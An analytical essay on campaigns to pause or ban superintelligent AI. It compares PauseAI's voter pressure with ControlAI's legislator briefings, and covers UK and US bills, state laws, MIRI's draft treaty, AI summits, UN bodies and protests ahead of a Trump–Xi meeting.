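PauseAI's leaders explain their approach with an imaginary meeting in Brussels. A policy expert briefs a member of the European Parliament on the danger of advanced AI and more or less convinces her, but she does nothing. To act, she would have to pick a fight with an industry that her own government is courting for investment and move before colleagues who would rather wait, and no constituent has written to her about the issue. In a second version of the story, voters have been writing to her for six months and seem likely to remember the issue at an election, so she can defend acting to her colleagues.

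The argument amounts to a simple condition. The member acts if

conviction + votes at stake ≥ political cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislator acts only if her conviction and the letters she gets from voters add up to at least 10. Her conviction is worth 1 before a briefing and 6 after it, and the letters are worth 5. The briefing alone brings the total to 6, as do the letters alone, but together they bring it to 11. On this account, PauseAI's letters and ControlAI's briefings work only in combination.

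PauseAI relies on the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that movements impress leaders when they seem worthy, united, numerous and committed. It therefore doesn't expect voters' letters to persuade through good writing, since even a clumsy letter shows that the voter cared enough to find out whom to write to.

The group has some evidence for this. It says that Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, told its conference at the European Parliament in February 2026 that she agreed with it but needed more public support. A politician's staff told an Australian volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although surveys showed that most Australians were worried about it. But a politician who asks for more public support may be refusing politely.

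PauseAI's leaders have since conceded that policymakers can act without pressure from voters, because a president can make a decision overnight for reasons of his own. But they argue that the next president can undo it just as quickly. Trump did this to Biden's executive order on AI.

### What PauseAI says it has done

Almost all the information about PauseAI's record comes from PauseAI itself. It says that it spent less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026 and built a presence in more than 15 countries, or under $40,000 per country. For the first half of 2026, it reported its first campaign coordinated across 12 national groups, the European Parliament conference, and the London march of about 300 people. It expected to run out of money in October, but later reported a donation that would fund it for another two months.

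These figures measure activity, and there is less evidence of influence. The most detailed evidence comes from the British branch, PauseAI UK, which costs about £100,000 a year. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter to Demis Hassabis, which criticised Google DeepMind for violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises made by AI companies. According to PauseAI UK, TIME's article on the letter was the first to establish that the government's AI Security Institute had not had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model. PauseAI UK notes this sequence, which suggests the letter may have had an effect, but Google may already have planned to give the institute access. The branch also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, and believes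 that three MPs used its notes in their speeches. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment that the branch had drafted.

Some of the claims are weaker than they first appear. PauseAI UK wrote that a film screening in Parliament had helped inform MPs and peers about AI legislation. When a sympathetic critic asked how many had come, the group's director, Joseph Miller, said two MPs, one peer and four or five staff. PauseAI also wrote that people at the discussion after the February march, including many who had come because of present-day harms, converged on the demand for a pause. One attendee disputed this and said that people at each table had simply listed their worries.

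The branch's forecasts drew more criticism. In one scenario, 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby Parliament, with 20 in every constituency, but covering all 650 constituencies would take 13,000. At the time, about 20 people organised for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 reliably turned up when asked. Miller put the chance of reaching 10,000 volunteers before AI transforms the world at about 20 percent with current funding, or 50 percent with ten staff.

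In the other scenario, protests keep doubling every seven months, an AI disaster shocks the public, and a million people march on Westminster. The critic pointed out that 300 marchers in February 2026 would become only about 10,000 by early 2029, so nearly all of the million would have to come because of the disaster. He gave a 0.5 chance that the growth continues, 0.1 that a suitable disaster happens and 0.1 that the government responds as hoped:

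0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 percent

Miller replied that a government is much more likely to respond once a disaster has happened, so the last figure was too low. He also put the chance of a disaster at 0.3. If the government then has an even chance of responding, the result is 7.5 percent, or 15 times as high. Neither estimate includes the chance that other countries would follow Britain, which is probably the least likely step. The baseline is also uncertain, because the February march was a joint event and perhaps half the crowd came for the other group.

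### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI starts with legislators. In December 2024, with no contacts in Parliament, its staff began cold-emailing British politicians. They offered each politician a briefing, asked them to sign a statement, and then asked those who signed to speak publicly and support an initiative in Parliament.

The fullest assessment, lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three staff did the work, and nearly half of the politicians they met who weren't already supporters went on to sign. Many of the figures come from ControlAI, and lgonza discloses a conflict of interest as a member of a group that works with it.

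Members of the public made little difference at this stage. Subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent British politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. This is weak evidence against PauseAI's theory, because signing is easy for a politician. Voters' letters should matter most when a politician has to defy party leaders, and nobody has measured their effect in that situation.

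The statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI but not a ban, so an MP could sign it and still oppose any limit on training. It notes that scientists and company chiefs have called extinction risk a priority, and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security".

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places it at or near the top for speed. The closest comparisons are these, with the yearly rates worked out from lgonza's totals.

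| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Supporters per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (from 2024) | 125 politicians, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 94 | A bill that the government opposes |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill (from 2020) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | No law yet |
| People's Pledge, for a vote on leaving the EU (from 2011) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | Referendum in 2016, after much other pressure |
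| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (from 2005) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

ControlAI gained about 35 MPs a year, well behind the People's Pledge and the Big Ask. But it began with an issue that almost no politician had heard of, and many of the Big Ask's supporters only signed a parliamentary motion. lgonza also says that ControlAI reached 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians, but that figure seems to come from dividing the signatories from every legislature by the membership of Westminster alone. The 93 signatories at Westminster make up between 6 and 7 percent of its members.

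ControlAI has also worked in Canada, the United States and Germany. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). In August, ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, gave the number as more than 400.

| Country | Supporters, August 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 125 | Two debates in the House of Lords, an amendment in March 2026 and a bill in September |
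| Canada | More than 30 | Parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence |
| United States | No count published | Briefings at more than 90 congressional offices and advice on a bill |
| Germany | No count published | Briefings |

The British total barely changed between May and August, though the home page gives only a rounded figure. By then ControlAI was asking for more than signatures. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes moving from raising awareness to arguing for a prohibition as lawmakers came to understand the issue.

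### A bill to ban superintelligence in Britain

ControlAI's supporters first tried to amend a government bill. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-signed it, far fewer than the 46 or so who had signed the statement.

On 8 September Sobel introduced his own bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI drew it up, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The bill defines superintelligence by its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Because building a system to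 test it against that definition would be unsafe, the bill also covers "precursors", the inputs and systems that could contribute to superintelligence. The state would monitor and restrict these. Most of the bill's practical effect would depend on how ministers defined precursors.

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the government did not think the bill was the right approach. The bill's second reading was set for 13 November, but Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time.

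The government controls most of that time, and industry has concentrated its lobbying there. lgonza counted 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Industry had reasons to meet ministers other than to block regulation, since the government wanted its investment. Still, ControlAI's supporters were mostly backbenchers and peers, who can embarrass a minister with their signatures but can't put a bill on the government's timetable.

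Former ministers may help with that. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, as leading ControlAI's campaign there. The campaign's results so far fit both groups' theories. Briefings persuaded people to sign, as ControlAI expected, but few signatories then did anything that required sacrifice, as PauseAI expected.

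### Why American campaigns went to the states

Congress has not passed a law that limits frontier AI, so state legislatures have offered an alternative. One party controls many of them, they pass bills within a single session, and a state can regulate any company that does business there. California also has most of the leading labs.

The first big attempt at an AI safety law in California was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, accept outside audits and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk, Hollywood actors and more than a hundred employees of AI companies supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a panel of academics for advice. The panel's report shaped SB 53, a narrower bill from the same sponsor, Scott Wiener,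 which became law the following year.

| State | Whom the law binds | What it requires | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
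| Illinois (HB 3773) | Employers | Tell workers when AI is used in hiring and similar decisions; do not use it in ways that discriminate | January 2026 |

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a lab with tens of billions in revenue. The New York bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger. It would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. After heavy industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to be more like California's law, and the maximum fine fell to $3 million.

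Illinois has regulated how people use AI. Besides the employment law, it banned companies in 2025 from offering AI as a therapist. These laws address concerns about jobs and mental health, but they do not regulate how AI models are trained.

The California and New York laws came mostly from the work of professional advocates and insiders. In California, policy groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project backed SB 53, Anthropic endorsed it, and the governor's panel supplied ideas for it. Street protests played little visible part. Years of public alarm don't explain the laws on their own, since the same alarm existed in states that passed nothing, though they may have made the subject respectable for legislators.

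### The fight over pre-emption

Companies that lose at the state level can ask Congress for pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The American pesticide industry used pre-emption against town ordinances in the 1990s. The AI industry has a better argument for it, because following fifty different sets of rules for one model could be expensive.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and groups that campaign for children's safety and musicians' rights opposed the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. AI risk groups were part of this coalition, but the governors and attorneys general, who were defending their own powers, had the most influence on Republican senators.

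A second attempt, through that year's defence bill, also failed. Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's rules stayed in force. The later Executive Order 14409 rejected burdensome regulation and ruled out mandatory licences for new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

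The AI industry has also spent money on elections. Transformer reported that a network of political action committees called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first named target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The best-funded opposition also came from within the industry, as Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. Leading the Future's $100 million is more than 160 times what PauseAI says it spent in total over three years.

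### Bills in Congress

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a companion bill in the House the next day. The Standard reports that the House version would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the training, modification and release of systems above 10²⁵ operations until the department had staff and safety rules. The ban on superintelligence would remain after the pause ended. Someone who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for 20 years.

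The threshold is one-tenth of California's. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025, so the pause would stop every leading American lab.

ControlAI advised on Sanders's bill, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, but had proposed a narrower one. Its founder, Miotti, said in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI had shared a draft with congressional offices in both parties. That draft would prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue. Sanders's bill adds a general pause, which probably makes it harder for Republicans to support.

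After the Democrats' victories in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original supporters, called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence to lead the party's agenda from the first day. The existing bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The bills would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and if Trump vetoed them, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. A Democratic majority can more easily hold hearings, summon company chiefs and refuse to pass pre-emption, which would be worthwhile but would not stop a training run.

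Narrower proposals have better prospects. In July, Republicans and Democrats together sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down increasingly autonomous systems. Anthropic has been lobbying for its own bill, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Under that bill, an independent evaluator, whom the company could pay, would have 72 hours to report a danger of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would then take the evidence to a federal judge, who could halt the model's release.

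California's law defines a catastrophe with almost the same numbers as Anthropic's bill. The bill goes further because it would let a judge block a model, but no other official or agency could order a lab to stop a release. If this limit applies to state officials, the bill would give the industry part of the pre-emption it has sought. The bill would do little about a model that a lab uses internally and never releases.

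Some people who want a pause worry about this kind of outcome. They argue that a mass movement creates political energy that more skilled players use for their own ends. They cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to control the railroads but which, by some accounts, ended up protecting them from competition. PauseAI answers that a clear demand, local groups that keep to a shared charter and habitual suspicion of industry make the movement harder to capture. These may protect the group itself, but they can't stop Congress from passing a company's bill and telling worried voters that it has dealt with the problem.

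### Data centres and local permission

Opponents of a data centre start from a much better position than opponents of an AI model, because the developer needs local permission and officials can block the project by doing nothing. Campaigners against GM crops in Europe had the same advantage.

American communities voted on around 45 ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to tracking figures in Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Residents did this largely without help from AI risk groups. Their main complaints were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

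Local campaigns against data centres have mostly changed where and how companies build. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex land for Project Blue, a very large data centre, and the developer continued on land outside the city. In Memphis, residents and civil rights groups fought the gas turbines xAI had installed to power its Colossus supercomputer. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines, and xAI installed more across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

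Enough local refusals of data centers could still slow the AI industry. Data Center Watch, a research firm's project that tracks local opposition, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025. But that total combines cancelled projects with delayed ones, which companies may still build. National politicians have responded to anger over electricity bills with a voluntary pledge by companies to cover more of their own power costs. If companies keep that promise, some of the opposition will go away without any change to AI research.

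AI risk groups therefore have to decide how closely to work with these residents. An organiser in Australia estimated that about half of the people who join PauseAI there care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. The group steers its messages to politicians back to extinction. The writer Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer, fears that a broad movement would push "untractable or misguided proposals". His worry is reasonable where the shared complaint is water use, since a data centre that uses less water can train the same model. It's weaker where both groups demand that companies get permission before building, because campaigners want to apply the same principle to models.

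### Amsterdam and the company everyone depends on

The Dutch government has power over AI that far larger countries lack, because ASML needs its licence to export the company's most advanced machines. PauseAI's protest in Amsterdam in December 2025 therefore made more sense than a protest in a small country's capital normally would, though there is no sign that it changed the policy of the government or ASML.

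The Netherlands had shown a few weeks earlier that it was willing to intervene in a chip company. On 30 September its economy minister used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, carmakers in several countries ran short of them, and the minister suspended his order on 19 November.

The Dutch government retreated in seven weeks when China retaliated over Nexperia, even though Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips. Refusing to supply the makers of American AI chips would provoke the United States, a much more powerful ally. The Netherlands was doing what Washington wanted when it restricted ASML's sales to China. ASML also depends on American suppliers, including its own light-source factory in San Diego, and the American government could threaten to cut them off. The ASML chokepoint is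 therefore probably most useful to campaigners after Washington has accepted some limit on AI and wants help enforcing it.

### Countries without leading developers

People who doubt the value of PauseAI's work point out that the group doesn't operate in the United States or China, where the frontier labs are. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation.) One potential donor guessed that a treaty is three times as likely to succeed if American politicians start it as if Australian ones do, but admitted having no evidence for the figure.

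The formula used earlier to compare targets gives a harsher answer. Australia has no frontier developer, so an Australian rule would cover almost none of the risky activity, and a campaign there matters only if it affects what other governments do. Suppose that Australia's support raised the chance of a worldwide treaty from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. With the same invented figures as before, that is worth

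0.001 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0005

which is less than a thirtieth of the 0.018 for pressing the government that controls most of the labs.

Still, Australians can lobby their own government with little effort. A member of Australia's lower house represents about 180,000 people and an American congressman about 760,000, so 50 letters come from a larger share of the Australian member's constituents. One volunteer in Tasmania got a meeting with an MP by sending a single letter. The volunteer can also vote in Australia but not in the United States. Canberra's low value as a target hardly matters to someone who would otherwise do nothing, but a donor who could fund a campaign in either country has more reason to choose the American one.

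Some countries without a leading American or Chinese company have more to offer campaigns. Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters and, according to PauseAI UK, the second-largest offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. It hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023 and set up an institute that tests frontier models, and other countries then set up similar institutes. Australia, Indonesia or Singapore can propose an agreement so that neither superpower has to ask first. PauseAI's members think this matters because a president can accept a neutral country's proposal without appearing to give in to his rival.

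A British ban on superintelligence would also prevent DeepMind from building it in London, but DeepMind's American parent company could move the work to California. Miotti accepts that a national law does not prevent development elsewhere, which is why both the British and American bills would require their governments to seek a treaty.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Polls offer campaigners some reason to start with national governments. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted various governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own country a lot or somewhat. The median was 53 percent for the European Union, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

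The US and Chinese governments, which could do most about frontier AI, are therefore the ones that people in other countries trust least. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that Trump and Xi will reach an agreement on AI, though people who distrust a government can still welcome its restraining its own companies.

Trust varied widely around the median. About 89 percent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI, against 22 percent of Greeks. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44 percent trusting their country and 47 percent not. Pew asked about the use of AI, which may have made people think of chatbots in schools or faked videos, so the results may not apply to the question of who should stop a training run. Pew did not ask about the United Nations or AI companies.

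The survey doesn't cover how much regulation people want. For that, Transformer cites the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of the British public, in which 72 percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023.

Trust also depends on who is in office. A few months after Trump's return to the White House, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats in Pew's American sample trusted the United States to regulate AI. When a campaign asks voters to demand federal action, it is asking Democrats to give more power to an administration most of them don't trust to regulate AI, and Republicans to demand rules their president has rejected.

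## Campaigns for a treaty on advanced AI

People in other countries put little trust in the US or Chinese government to regulate AI, but no plan for a worldwide halt can work without both. Treaty campaigners mostly accept that both are needed and disagree about how to get them to negotiate. Some have worked through summits and the UN, and others have asked one friendly government to call talks. In November 2026, Stop the AI Race addressed the US and Chinese presidents by name.

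### Why not start with one country

PauseAI tells its supporters that, because of the AI race, "we should not expect a local pause". Its public statement asks governments to sign a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people can build them safely and control them democratically. PauseAI later dropped the word "temporary" from the statement because some readers took it as a prediction that the safety problem would be solved soon. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group's leaders call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal", chosen partly because a movement needs one simple demand.

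PauseAI cites the treaties on blinding lasers and CFCs as precedents. They show that governments can ban a technology by treaty, but both were fairly easy cases because no army relied on blinding lasers and the largest CFC maker expected to sell the substitutes. Governments value frontier AI far more than either technology.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from Yudkowsky and Soares's research centre MIRI, makes a more careful argument by estimating how long a partial halt would last. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The estimates are rough, and they measure the time until someone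 reaches today's frontier, which may still be a long way from superintelligence.

Campaigners' case for a treaty doesn't depend on the near-certainty of extinction claimed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a 10 percent chance would be enough, because nuclear plant regulators already act on risks hundreds of times less likely. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's argument into separate claims and finds that two are argued far less fully than the rest: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now.

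Scher and colleagues make a stronger argument about timing than the book does. Every year of delay puts more chips in more places, and may give governments time to build secret facilities. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains such models. Scher and colleagues reply much more briefly to rival plans, such as building better defences or using AI to solve the safety problem.

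### What MIRI's draft would do

Campaigners have been drafting treaties since at least November 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium based on limits to computing power. The most detailed draft so far is MIRI's, published in November 2025. AFP's reports date it to May 2026, which is when MIRI posted a short summary.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. An Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, would decide unanimously, and a technical body under it would track chips, inspect sites and update the limits. The opening article follows the wording of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while MIRI's draft would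 let nobody build superintelligence.

The limits apply to the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring; further training of an existing model must stay below 10²³ |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The prohibition starts at a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, so it would cover even a model like DeepSeek's R1, which became famous for being cheap and used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in training. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the technical body could authorise special training runs for medical or safety purposes.

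The draft would also make owners move any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored sites. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The reason for choosing such a small number becomes clearer with some arithmetic. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second at a precision that labs commonly use for training. If 16 of them run at half that speed, they do

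16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second

and reach 10²² in about two weeks, but need about four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model but not a banned one.

This protection weakens if research continues. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ calculations to train would take 10²⁴ ÷ 81, or about 1.2 × 10²², and the same 16 chips would finish training it in 18 days. The draft therefore also prohibits or controls some research, including work on more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call these restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. They think governments could enforce them, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary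 skills, and inspectors could use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

Under the proposed treaty, a government that suspected another of cheating could demand an answer within five days and ask for a short-notice inspection. Penalties range from sanctions to, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on a facility that is building superintelligence. MIRI argues that a frightened state might attack anyway, and that inspections give it an alternative. But a clause that authorises an attack could also make one easier to justify on poor evidence. A party must give 12 months' notice to leave, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from which North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

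Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under an agreement the world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and investors would lose money. They also accept that governments could abuse the powers to monitor chips and researchers. But they argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence.

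### Summits

PauseAI's modest first aim was for one government to host a summit on AI safety, and Britain announced one in June 2023. Two events shortly before the announcement explain it better than PauseAI's campaign does. In late May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and a few days later hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction risk. PauseAI points out that the announcement came five weeks after its first protest, but its protest in Parliament Square to demand a summit was on 8 June, the day after the announcement.

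| Summit | What campaigners did | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Protested beforehand and outside | A declaration by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU that AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | PauseAI protests in about a dozen countries | Voluntary safety commitments from 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | PauseAI protests in several countries | A statement on inclusive AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign |
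| New Delhi, February 2026 | A PauseAI petition and emails to policymakers | A voluntary declaration |

No summit produced a binding limit, and the organisers gave safety less attention as the series went on. Before the Paris summit, PauseAI heard that safety would be one of five tracks and that the French organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed "alarmist discourse". The group expected little from the summit, and little came of it. The host government chooses the agenda, so campaigners who secure a summit on safety can find that the next one focuses on something else. After the Delhi summit, PauseAI turned to the EU. On 23 February 2026 it demonstrated outside the European Parliament to ask the EU to start negotiations for a global treaty, which the EU could do without waiting for another summit.

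### The UN and the red lines deadline

In July 2023 PauseAI protested twice outside the British foreign ministry to ask the UN Security Council for a pause on the largest training runs. Britain was chairing the Council that month and had scheduled the Council's first debate on AI. Campaigners have reason to appeal to the Council because its decisions can bind every UN member. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto those decisions, so a pause there would need American and Chinese consent, as a treaty would.

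The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the General Assembly in September 2025, had wider support. Its more than 200 prominent signatories included Nobel laureates and senior AI researchers. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what nobody may do with AI or let AI do, such as giving an AI control of nuclear weapons or letting one copy itself without permission. Such a list is easier to support than a halt because a government can sign it without stopping any company's current business.

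In late November 2026, with about five weeks to go, no such agreement was in sight. The deadline was probably always too early. The landmine treaty took 14 months from Canada's invitation to the signing, with a host government, a first draft and dozens of willing states. The red lines campaigners allowed 15 months, but started with only some sympathetic governments and no host or draft. A missed deadline can still be useful if it makes governments explain themselves, but this one has received much less attention than the UN's 2026 target for autonomous weapons.

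The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and write reports that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, which ends with a summary by its chairs. Neither can negotiate a treaty, and both deal only with civilian uses of AI. The United States opposed even these bodies, and in February 2026 was one of two countries that voted against the panel's list of members.

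The panel could still matter in the way the UN's climate panel did. Governments set up the climate panel in 1988, its first report came out in 1990, and a climate convention followed in 1992. That was quick for diplomacy, but the convention did not oblige any country to cut emissions by a fixed amount.

In November 2025, Chinese president Xi Jinping proposed another international body, a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set rules and might be based in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Its declared purpose is to make AI a public good for all countries, which is quite different from preventing anyone from building more powerful AI.

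### Asking one government to begin

A campaign can also ask a single government to call treaty talks. In September 2026, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned of extinction, PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, told supporters to drop everything and contact politicians. Fournes's *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* suggested a different demand for each country.

- In the United States, Trump should negotiate a pause treaty with Xi, and might win a Nobel Peace Prize for it.
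- In Britain, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, should announce a summit to negotiate the treaty, as a successor to Bletchley.
- Elsewhere, governments should act within their own borders and press Washington to join.

The campaigns seek the same remedy from different targets. The British demand is the smallest, since Burnham could call a summit without a vote or a law. But he had no plans to support the British bill to ban superintelligence, and a summit without Trump could decide little. The third demand resembles the boomerang pattern, with governments in place of human rights groups, and is just as weak against Washington.

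Some leaders may be willing anyway. The day before the Shenzhen meeting, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global rules on AI an "enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop them, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. This is roughly what ControlAI's supporters in the Canadian parliament want, though Carney hasn't offered to host anything.

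"Pacing the Frontier", the July letter from AI company employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (The Standard, *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*). A copy of the list saved on the day of publication shows 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly one in four, were anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). This suggests that some employees saw a risk in signing even though their bosses had signed too.

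The signatories therefore want the ability to slow down, but the letter doesn't ask anyone to use it yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". Campaigners overstate what the letter says when they cite it as support for a treaty that bans superintelligence. The letter does support the verification part of MIRI's plan, because nobody can agree to a limit without a way to check compliance.

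### The November protests

On Saturday 14 November, five days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, Stop the AI Race held its fourth demonstration since March, demanding that the two presidents negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and about 100 marched in Paris, according to La Nación. The newspaper also reported simultaneous rallies in some 20 cities, including Montreal and Berlin, but Enikos, which ran a Greek version of the same AFP story, said only that the group had announced them. Soares joined a rally in Washington.

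The San Francisco crowd was smaller than in July, when estimates ran from 200 to 400. Even if every city had matched San Francisco, the total would have been 3,000. Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student, told AFP that people might hear the movement as a whisper, but that if everyone kept whispering together they would make a lot of noise. The protests did spread to more cities, which has some value for a campaign that wants many governments to act.

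The group also stayed outside OpenAI's office while it addressed two presidents. Protesting there attracts reporters and is convenient for local supporters, but the location has little connection to Xi. A crowd in San Francisco can include people whose votes matter to the senators who would have to approve a treaty. The marchers have no comparable link to anyone in the Chinese government.

### What happened in Shenzhen

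In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Daily Sabah reported that they were due to work out the details in Shenzhen.

On the morning of 19 November, before the talks, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said, in the fuller quotation in The Daily Jagran (2026), "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". (SI, for superintelligence, is his administration's term for AI in general, so he was not talking specifically about the technology that protesters want to ban.)

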